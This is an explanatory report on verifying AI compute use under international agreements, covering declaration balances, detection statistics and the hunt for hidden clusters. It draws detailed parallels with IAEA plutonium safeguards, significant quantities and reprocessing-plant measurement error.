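# Tolerated discrepancy and detection probability in AI compute accounting

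## Declared compute, measured compute and the gap between them

Compute accounting is a proposed way of checking how a company or country uses its AI chips. The company or country declares what it did with its computing power over some period, and an inspector measures how much computing power was at work and compares the two figures. They never match exactly. Nuclear inspectors, who compare accounting records with measurements of plutonium and uranium, have long had to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate and how sure they can be of catching a real theft behind it. Nobody has yet had to decide this in practice for AI, and nearly all the AI figures come from proposals and outside estimates.

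### What there is to count

"Compute" means computing power. In AI it comes mostly from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of those were running (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1.7 million for OpenAI alone.

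Those figures describe capacity at a moment. To find the work chips do over a period, the usual formula, given in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), multiplies peak speed by utilisation, seconds of activity and number of chips. The result is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A thousand H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, do about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in thirty days at 30% utilisation. A simpler measure is the chip-hour, one accelerator in use for one hour. Over the same thirty days, those chips come to 720,000 chip-hours, whatever their utilisation.

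### Why limit research compute

Regulators have so far set their thresholds by the size of single training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals for international agreements mostly do the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would prohibit training runs above a set threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other four leave the threshold unspecified.

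A ceiling on training runs leaves most of a developer's research untouched. The run that produces a released model follows many experiments, abandoned models and the generation of synthetic data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for which they could estimate both final-run and total R&D compute spending. Final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and less than a quarter at the Chinese companies Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%). The sample is small, the error bars are wide, and the figures measure money, not operations. But the share is low at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

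In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) makes the case for going further and restricting research itself. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works from a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that if a treaty capped only the chips used for training, progress would continue through better algorithms and data, and algorithms improve mainly through research. AI systems may also come to do most of that research. A developer's research compute would then include the chips that run its own models as researchers, as well as those that train new ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. A limit on research compute would have to separate these two uses within the same fleet.

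There is disagreement about whether the limit would constrain research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. No plausible cap would stop work on that scale. But practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers must test at scale to advance the frontier. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of compute limits frontier research. The proposal to cap research compute is based on the belief that these large tests matter a good deal.

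### What a declaration would contain

The subject's terminology comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), which borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that declares its compute use, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration. A prover may be a company, or a government that is responsible for the companies on its territory.

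In their scheme, the prover declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and how it uses them. The declarations about use are far more sensitive, since they would include model weights, training code, training and usage data, and whatever else the checks require, such as intermediate results and records of how heavily the hardware was used. Companies aren't expected to hand this information openly to a foreign inspector, so computers vetted by both sides would process it and release little more than a verdict. The scheme covers only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users.

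Under a cap on research compute, the declaration would also have to sort jobs by purpose, because experiments count against the limit and serving customers does not. Some of the records this requires already exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes audits in which an inspector uses a cloud provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to work out how much compute each customer received. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their cloud providers hold a second set of records that a verifier could compare with the declaration. However, a customer can spread its work over several providers, so the audits would need those providers to share information.

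### The balance

Once the verifier has a declaration and a measurement, the bookkeeping is simple:

available compute = declared use + idle time + unaccounted-for compute

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million chip-hours available over a thirty-day month. The prover declares jobs totaling 6 million chip-hours, and meters show chips idle for another million. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours are a little under 3% of the total, equal to about 278 chips running continuously all month. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent quantity in their accounting "material unaccounted for".

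The verifier has to measure idle time itself, because otherwise the prover could close any gap by reporting more idle hours. Research also produces a lot of idle time. Denain and Wu mention waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, all of which leave chips underused. An honest research lab's accounts will therefore be harder to reconcile than those of a lab that only serves customers. The balance also doesn't expose false labels. If the prover declares a forbidden experiment as customer service, the totals still match, and the verifier can catch it only by examining the declared jobs themselves, for instance by re-running a sample.

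Even with truthful labels and untampered meters, some gap will remain, because measurements are imprecise and the verifier must estimate how much computing a job should have needed. Baker and colleagues say that if declared uses account for a "sufficiently high fraction" of the measured total, the prover cannot have run a large undeclared project on those machines. Their description of the method gives no figure for that fraction. Negotiators have to agree on four numbers to work it out.

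The parties to a compute agreement must decide how much undeclared compute would matter (the equivalent of a "significant quantity" in nuclear inspections), how likely the verifier should be to detect a diversion of that size and how soon, and how often they will accept a false alarm about an honest prover. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses values of this kind for plutonium and uranium. No one has agreed on such values for compute.

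### The alarm threshold

If a verifier checked an honest prover's books every month, it would measure more compute than the prover declared in some months and less in others, so the gaps would scatter around zero. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures the width of this scatter. If many small independent errors make up each gap, the scatter follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, and about two thirds of the months fall within one sigma of zero.

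The verifier now picks a false-alarm probability, a. The statistician's z(1−a) is the number of sigmas that a normal error exceeds with probability a, which is 1.645 when a is 5% and 2.326 when a is 1%. The verifier raises an alarm when

unaccounted-for compute > z(1−a) × σ

The right-hand side is the tolerated discrepancy. An honest prover will exceed it with probability a, by construction.

Next suppose the prover really does divert an amount S. The whole bell curve shifts to the right by S, and the gap the verifier sees is S plus the usual error. An alarm follows if the error exceeds z(1−a) × σ − S. With Φ(x) for the probability that a normal error falls below x sigmas, the chance of detection is

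detection probability = Φ(S/σ − z(1−a))

With a 5% false alarm rate, a verifier detects a diversion of 3.29 sigma with probability Φ(3.29 − 1.645) = Φ(1.645), or 95%. If the prover diverts only 1.645 sigma, which is exactly the tolerated discrepancy, the probability falls to Φ(0), or 50%, because measurement error is as likely to push the gap above the threshold as below it. At these settings, the diversion that a verifier can reliably catch is therefore twice the tolerated discrepancy.

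Suppose sigma is 1% of the hypothetical cluster's available compute, or 72,000 chip-hours. Nobody has demonstrated this figure in a working data centre. The alarm threshold is then about 118,000 chip-hours. The verifier has about a 40% chance of detecting a diversion of 100,000 chip-hours and about an 87% chance of detecting one of 200,000. The chance reaches 95% at 237,000 chip-hours, which is equivalent to 329 chips running around the clock.

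The 200,000 chip-hours left over in the example are well above the threshold. An honest prover would show a gap that large in about three months out of a thousand. This is not the probability that the prover is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is. Exceeding the threshold opens an inquiry. Baker and colleagues list the steps that could follow, in order of severity: a request for clarification, a closer investigation of the suspect site, more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of clusters, and partial penalties.

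### Why the numbers are not free

For a given sigma, the negotiators can choose any two of the diversion size, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability, and those two determine the third. The table gives the diversion size, in multiples of sigma, that a single check detects with the stated probability.

| False alarms per check | Caught 50% of the time | Caught 80% of the time | Caught 95% of the time |
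|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.49 | 3.29 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.17 | 3.97 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.93 | 4.74 |

Frequent checks give earlier warning, but each one is another chance to accuse an honest party. Twelve monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. To bring that down to 5% of years, the verifier must lower the monthly rate to about 0.43%. The smallest diversion it can catch 95% of the time in a single month then rises from 3.29 sigma to about 4.3 sigma, or from 329 chips to about 430 in the hypothetical cluster.

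The verifier could instead compare declared and measured compute once a year. If each month's error is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the annual check catches 95 chips running all year with 95% probability. If the same meter reads high every month, the errors don't cancel and the figure stays at 329 chips. Either way, the verifier may learn of a diversion up to a year late. Catching small diversions quickly, with few false accusations, requires a smaller sigma, and therefore better meters and better models of what each job should consume.

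Outside estimates show roughly how large sigma can be when a verifier has no access. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. A 90% interval on a normal curve extends 1.645 sigma to each side, so its full width is 3.29 sigma, which is also the diversion that a verifier would catch 95% of the time with 5% false alarms. For Epoch's estimate, that width is 934,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the central estimate. The comparison is rough because Epoch's interval reflects an analyst's uncertainty about public disclosures, not the scatter of meter readings. With meters inside the data centres and a sigma of 1%, the detectable diversion for a fleet of that size would fall to about 57,000 H100-equivalents, still some seven thousand times the 8 that were enough for half of the innovations Scher cites. Baker and colleagues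 acknowledge that methods built on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise.

### Declared chips and hidden chips

A compute balance sheet covers only chips that the verifier knows about, so it gives no information about an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues make this distinction in their framework. Subgoal 1 is to verify declared uses, both that the prover did what it claimed and that what it did was allowed. Subgoal 2 is to detect what the prover left out, and it splits into 2.A, undeclared use of declared clusters, and 2.B, undeclared clusters. Compute accounting helps with 2.A, but for 2.B the verifier needs other means, such as chip registries, inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

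Different rules require different searches. A cap on how many chips a country may own requires only a search for hidden chips, because the cap doesn't limit how chips are used. A cap on research compute requires both searches, and a way to distinguish research from other work on the declared machines.

The technical work is further along on declared clusters than on hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes that the verifier record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The prover would then have to show that its declared jobs fit this record. The paper covers the accuracy and completeness of declarations for known clusters, not hidden ones. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100-equivalents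 in the world. The lowest capacity threshold for requiring a licence or monitoring that *How to Catch a GPU* records is 16 H100s.

A prover who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lower risk, so the chance of detection under the whole agreement is roughly that of its weakest branch. Baker and colleagues add that the prover could also split the compute between both routes. Suppose the amount that matters is 3.29 sigma and the prover takes half of it from declared clusters and half from hidden ones. The discrepancy in the accounting check is then only 1.645 sigma, and the chance of an alarm drops from 95% to 50%. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each branch at half the amount that matters overall. But to detect half the amount with the same probability and false-alarm rate, the verifier must also halve sigma.

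### Agreements in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no reported agreement between companies or states obliges anyone to declare research compute to an outside verifier, though the idea of limiting it has become mainstream. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to pace the development of their most capable models. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the coordination he proposes could extend to the amount of training compute and to the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. His most distant step, coordination that includes undemocratic governments, would need verified compliance and international inspection. The firm adds that American antitrust law may treat a pact among competitors to slow down as a restriction of output, so companies may not be able to agree on a compute cap without their government.

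The American government has preferred a lighter arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It commits the companies to internal controls, internal teams that check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have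 a board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors are to monitor the safety of models, and the published commitments do not mention how much compute a company uses or for what.

In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a line for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither quoted passage mentions compute. In November, the two presidents reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions. The understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

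The closest thing to a compute declaration in force is the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which relies on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined EU, US and UK rules and found that none provides an independent technical way to check whether the reported figure is correct or whether the developer has disclosed every run.

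## Eight kilograms of plutonium: how the IAEA sets its detection goals

The IAEA has planned its inspections around numerical goals since the 1970s. It inspects states that promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to build nuclear weapons. These states may run reactors and fuel plants, but they must declare all their nuclear material, and the inspectors check that none has gone missing. The 1972 model for the inspection agreements gives the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". The IAEA Bulletin has explained that, because of the last phrase, the agency doesn't have to find out what a state did with the missing material.

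The model agreement defined neither "timely" nor "significant". The job of defining them went to a committee of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group identified four quantities that needed values. A compute agreement would have to set values for the same four. SAGSI sent its values to the IAEA in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

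### Significant quantities

The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and a larger share of enriched uranium. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg in low enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors.

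A significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium, is an amount missing from a store or a plant. It includes an allowance for what a bomb-maker would lose as scrap and residue when turning oxide powder into metal and then casting and machining it. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is roughly one such core plus 30%. A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction and varies with the shape and density of the material.

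Only the uranium-235 counts, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. The 25 kg could be contained in 125 kg of uranium at 20% or in less than 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium at 93.5%. The 75 kg corresponds to nearly two tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel at 4%. The sudden change at 20% has odd effects. Cochran gives the example of 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20%, which contains about 75 kg of uranium-235 and so counts as one significant quantity. Enriching it further would yield almost 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about three significant quantities.

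### Conversion times and timeliness goals

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. This conversion time is shortest for metal and longest for low enriched uranium. The table lists it beside the target detection times from the 2001 edition of the glossary (IAEA, 2002).

| Material diverted | Conversion time | Target detection time |
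|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds, fresh mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed with dummy parts, and has built and tested the non-nuclear components. The times exclude transporting the material and assembling the weapon.

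The shortest figure has some historical support. Cochran reconstructed the last weeks of work on Little Boy, the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. By 14 July 1945 the plant at Oak Ridge had produced only about 3 kg more highly enriched uranium than the bomb required. Shipment to Los Alamos took two days, and the last parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Cochran concluded that Los Alamos made those parts in nine days or less.

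The figure for irradiated fuel depends heavily on the assumption that the necessary plants already exist, including a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study estimating that a small clandestine reprocessing plant could start up four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A state would therefore need more than one to three months if it still had to build the plant, but might need less if the plant was ready.

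For irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, the target detection time equals the upper end of the conversion time. For metal it is at least three times as long. A state that took 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish bomb parts about three weeks before the next one, which could reveal the diversion but would probably come too late to stop it. Cochran calls the longer target for metal puzzling. He argues that even detection within ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy, since the agency's staff would still be writing their report to its Board of Governors. He would bar states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity in metal or pure-compound form. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states have kept inspections less frequent than the goals require.

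### The inspection goal and its sampling plans

For each facility, the agency sets an inspection goal with a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component covers diversion of a significant quantity over a material balance period, the interval between two full stocktakings, as well as undeclared production of plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the site. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once. Inspectors check for this with interim visits spaced according to the target detection times. In a protracted diversion, the state removes many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. Inspectors look for this in the full balance, but measurement errors at a large plant may hide it.

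Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they check a random sample. In the 2001 edition the IAEA gave two planning levels for the chance of detection, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and put the false-alarm probability at 5% or less. The 2022 edition offers 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. The number of containers to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain the goal amount.

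Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kg. An inspector must check 44 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, or 6 cans for a 20% chance. These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an empty can. A state could also take a little from each of many cans, so inspectors measure part of the sample more precisely to detect small losses.

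The 20% chance of detection covers only the accounting checks. Seals and cameras add to a diverter's risk, but the IAEA can't express their contribution in the same way. The agency also hopes to deter diversion, and it describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

Where material flows through a plant as powder or solution, the IAEA relies on the material balance. A 90% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a 5% false alarm rate, requires that quantity to be at least 2.93 times sigma, the standard deviation of the balance. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so sigma can be no larger than about 2.7 kg.

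### What Iraq concealed

The extent of Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme became known after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's account of the reforms that followed doesn't name Iraq, but refers to undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states whose agreements covered all their nuclear material. The agency already had the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in those states, but in practice it had concentrated on declared facilities. Inspectors could meet every quantity and timeliness goal at those facilities and learn nothing about a plant the state hadn't declared. Compute accounts could likewise balance while an undeclared cluster went undetected.

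The reforms took most of the decade. In September 1992 the Director General brought in SAGSI and placed particular importance on undeclared material and activities, according to Mayhew (2023). In February 1993 the Board endorsed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states could tell the agency about nuclear material, specified equipment and other relevant materials beyond what their agreements required. That year the agency also launched Programme 93+2 to help inspectors verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

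The agency could carry out some of the programme's measures under its existing powers, but others needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that brings the protocol into force must report more about its nuclear activities and plans and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also gained a new tool, environmental sampling, which can detect particles of highly enriched uranium on surfaces inside a plant declared to make only low enriched uranium.

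In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a particular state remained in peaceful activities. It can draw this "broader conclusion" only for a state with an Additional Protocol. This conclusion affects the detection goals because inspectors who have found no sign of secret conversion plants have less reason to assume that the state could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts within days. The agency may then accept longer detection times and lighter inspection at some facilities.

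The reform didn't settle how reliably inspectors could find a hidden plant. In his 2005 paper, Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's analysis of a centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. It would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres, and it would release very little material for environmental sampling to detect. Cochran thought a state could build and run such a plant with little risk of detection.

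### Uniform criteria and State-level approaches

Between 1988 and 1995 the agency developed its Safeguards Criteria, which specify what inspectors must check at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. The same rules applied whatever a state's technical abilities, because the agency assumed it could never rule out that a state had the means to turn diverted material into a weapon.

The newer method looks at the state as a whole, and analysts work out the plausible paths by which it could acquire one significant quantity in metallic form. The state might, for example, divert declared spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared facility and convert the product to metal at an undeclared site. The agency sets objectives for detecting activity along these paths and gives each objective a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant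 quantity within a set period. It weighs six factors, including the state's fuel cycle, the quality of its accounting system and its record of cooperation. Analysts do not consider the state's intentions when they work out the paths.

The IAEA began writing these State-level approaches in the early 2000s for states with a broader conclusion and later extended them to others. For states without one, the Safeguards Criteria still largely determine inspections. The 2001 IAEA Safeguards Glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that could pass between a diversion and its discovery, which roughly matched the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it as the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, such as the time from the diversion to the end of the path.

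This lets the agency focus where a state could move fastest. It also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check, because each approach is an internal document, whereas the one-month goal for plutonium metal was public. The significant quantity stayed at 8 kg.

### The dispute over 8 kg

In August 1994 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the agency to cut its significant quantities to about an eighth of their size, or 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine (1995) set out the technical case in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*. They estimated that the Nagasaki design would have yielded about one kiloton with a 3 kg core. In 1951 the United States tested devices that yielded about one kiloton with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched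 uranium. For a yield of 20 kilotons, Cochran and Paine estimated that a state with low technical capability would need 6 kg of plutonium and one with high capability would need 3 kg.

The agency replied that only nuclear-weapon states had the techniques to make a bomb from such small amounts, and that its own values were for a state's first bomb. Cochran and Paine answered that safeguards cover every non-weapon state, including technically advanced ones such as Japan and Germany, and that the published literature by then described how to compress a core efficiently. They also argued that a significant quantity should be well below the amount needed for a bomb, because a state can divert material from several places at once. The allowance for manufacturing losses instead raised the figure, they said, even though a bomb-maker could recover some of those losses.

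American regulators already used lower figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security rules to 2 kg or more of plutonium, and the Department of Energy did the same for 2 kg or more of pure plutonium metal. These rules mainly guard against theft from American facilities, so they don't by themselves show how much plutonium a foreign government would need for a first bomb.

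Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote the agency's reply, which is reprinted in Cochran and Paine's appendices. He said that repeated reviews had covered the mass and isotopic composition of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had not produced enough reason to change the values. He also pointed out that there is some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, not only of 8 kg or more.

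His second point is correct but only partly reassuring. A plant whose balance just meets the goal has a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The same test would detect a loss of 4 kg about 43% of the time and a loss of 1 kg about 10% of the time, only twice the false-alarm rate.

The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the values were too high, but that its member states set them. The agency was then spending about $68 million a year to inspect some 1,000 facilities with 200 inspectors, and he thought lower thresholds could easily double the cost. A representative of the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels, which extracted plutonium from spent fuel, said the real aim of the proposal was to shut down her industry.

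The physicist Richard Garwin favoured lowering the plutonium value to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing a lower standard because it wasn't clear that terrorists could make a weapon with so little. His doubt about terrorists is reasonable, but safeguards are meant to catch governments, many of which have far better engineers.

*Reconsideration of Significant Quantity (SQ) for Pu* (Woo et al., 2021) reopened the question because of growing interest in low-yield nuclear weapons, which need less plutonium. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to the common description of 8 kg as the minimum amount for a bomb. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He says that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often,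 and that any change is politically charged because the agency is chronically underfunded. For the store of 100 cans, the sampling formula gives a somewhat smaller increase, from 44 cans checked per visit to 69. For a goal of 1 kg, the inspector would check 90 cans, with measurements good enough to notice a half-empty one.

The IAEA uses the significant quantity both to estimate how much material a bomb requires and to plan inspections. The cost of inspections is a legitimate reason to choose a larger planning unit, but it does not affect how much plutonium a bomb needs. Cochran and Paine make the stronger argument about capable states, and Kyd largely conceded it. An inspection that meets the goal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that no material was diverted, because a state might have diverted enough for a small weapon without much risk of discovery.

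### Twenty-four IAEA tools applied to AI

The detection goals are only one part of the IAEA's work. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for a counterpart to each in the monitoring of AI models and compute. She groups them by whether the information comes from the state's declarations, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and satellite images. She rates each tool's feasibility on four criteria: technical difficulty, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. The ratings are her own judgement, not the result of trials, and they don't cover how likely a tool is to catch a violation.

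Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, she rates the Open Source Information System highest. Twice a day, the IAEA adds news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts to this database for its analysts to review. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without anyone's permission.

Krawec rates the Voluntary Reporting Scheme of 1993 as moderately feasible. AI companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add summaries of compute use, reports of incidents and details of outside audits. She thinks companies might do so to head off stricter legislation. But a company that wanted to hide a project could leave it out.

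Krawec gives the physical inventory listing a low rating. In nuclear safeguards, this is an itemised list of all the material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and location, which the IAEA uses to calculate the material balance. Her AI version is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including chips, processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. She considers the idea sound, but it requires a central body that can compel companies to report, and no such body exists. Compute accounting would need such a list to establish how much compute is available.

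## Plutonium missing on paper: measurement error in reprocessing plants

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and extracts the plutonium. The IAEA's 8 kg goal is hardest to meet at these plants, because the largest ones handle about a thousand times that much plutonium a year, mostly as liquid or powder. Measurement error alone can be many times 8 kg. Several operators have reported shortfalls of tens or hundreds of kilograms, which often took years to explain.

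### The material balance

To keep its accounts, an operator divides the site into areas and periodically stops work, cleans out the equipment and measures all the nuclear material it finds. Large plants usually do this once a year. For the period between two such stocktakings, the balance is

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of material that should be present according to the books minus the amount the operator measures in the closing inventory. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and sends out 7,900 kg in products and waste. It should have 200 kg left. If the operator measures only 170 kg, the MUF is 30 kg.

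At a reactor or a store, the material is in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Inspectors count them and check their identity, and the MUF should be exactly zero. The IAEA investigates any other result as a sign of a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. Mistakes with items can be large. In March 2011 a Japanese utility loaded fresh fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into the Genkai 3 reactor, which did not then start up. *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) explains that Japan's public declarations for 2011 and 2012 left this fuel out of every category. Better measurement would not have prevented this omission of 80 significant quantities.

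Operators of a reprocessing plant calculate the amount of plutonium in a tank from the volume of liquid and the concentration in a sample, and both measurements have errors. Some plutonium, called hold-up, stays behind in pipes, filters and cracks. Some leaves in waste, such as the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel, where instruments measure it poorly. The MUF is therefore almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has taken any plutonium.

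Repeating a measurement reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated gauge. In the 1970s the IAEA used operating experience to set the error it expects in each type of plant's material balance, and its 2022 glossary still lists these values. The table gives them as standard deviations relative to the amount handled. The last column shows, for each tonne handled, the loss that a balance would detect 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate.

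| Type of plant | Expected error | Detectable loss per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 7 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 10 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 16 kg |
| Reprocessing (uranium) | 0.8% | 26 kg |
| Reprocessing (plutonium) | 1.0% | 33 kg |
| Scrap storage | 4% | 132 kg |
| Waste storage | 25% | 823 kg |

### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of the fuel is plutonium, so the plant would handle about 8,000 kg of it. With a 1% error, sigma is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, made this calculation in a 2009 report quoted by Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

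For a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, the loss must be 3.29 sigma, or about 263 kg, which is almost 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If someone stole 8 kg, an annual balance would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were stolen.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990) that it was reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they met the IAEA's detection goals, and that at large plants they could not. He calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg for Rokkasho, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The fullest summary of his argument is in Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

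Under the formula, an alarm would go off at 123 kg, and a diversion of 246 kg, twice that amount, would set it off 95% of the time. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the 246 kg slightly differently, as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could be 95% certain that it had happened.

The IAEA knew about the problem. For a time it used a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at a particular plant could actually detect. It calculated this amount with the formula that Miller used:

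detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput between stocktakings

The IAEA's revised criteria of 1991 no longer mentioned this goal. Lyman notes that some saw the change as a move towards stricter standards, but that it could also have concealed how poor the capabilities were. The formula still applied. In 2006 Johnson acknowledged that Rokkasho could not come close to the 8 kg goal even with an error of 0.7% to 0.8%. At 0.7%, the detectable loss would still be 184 kg.

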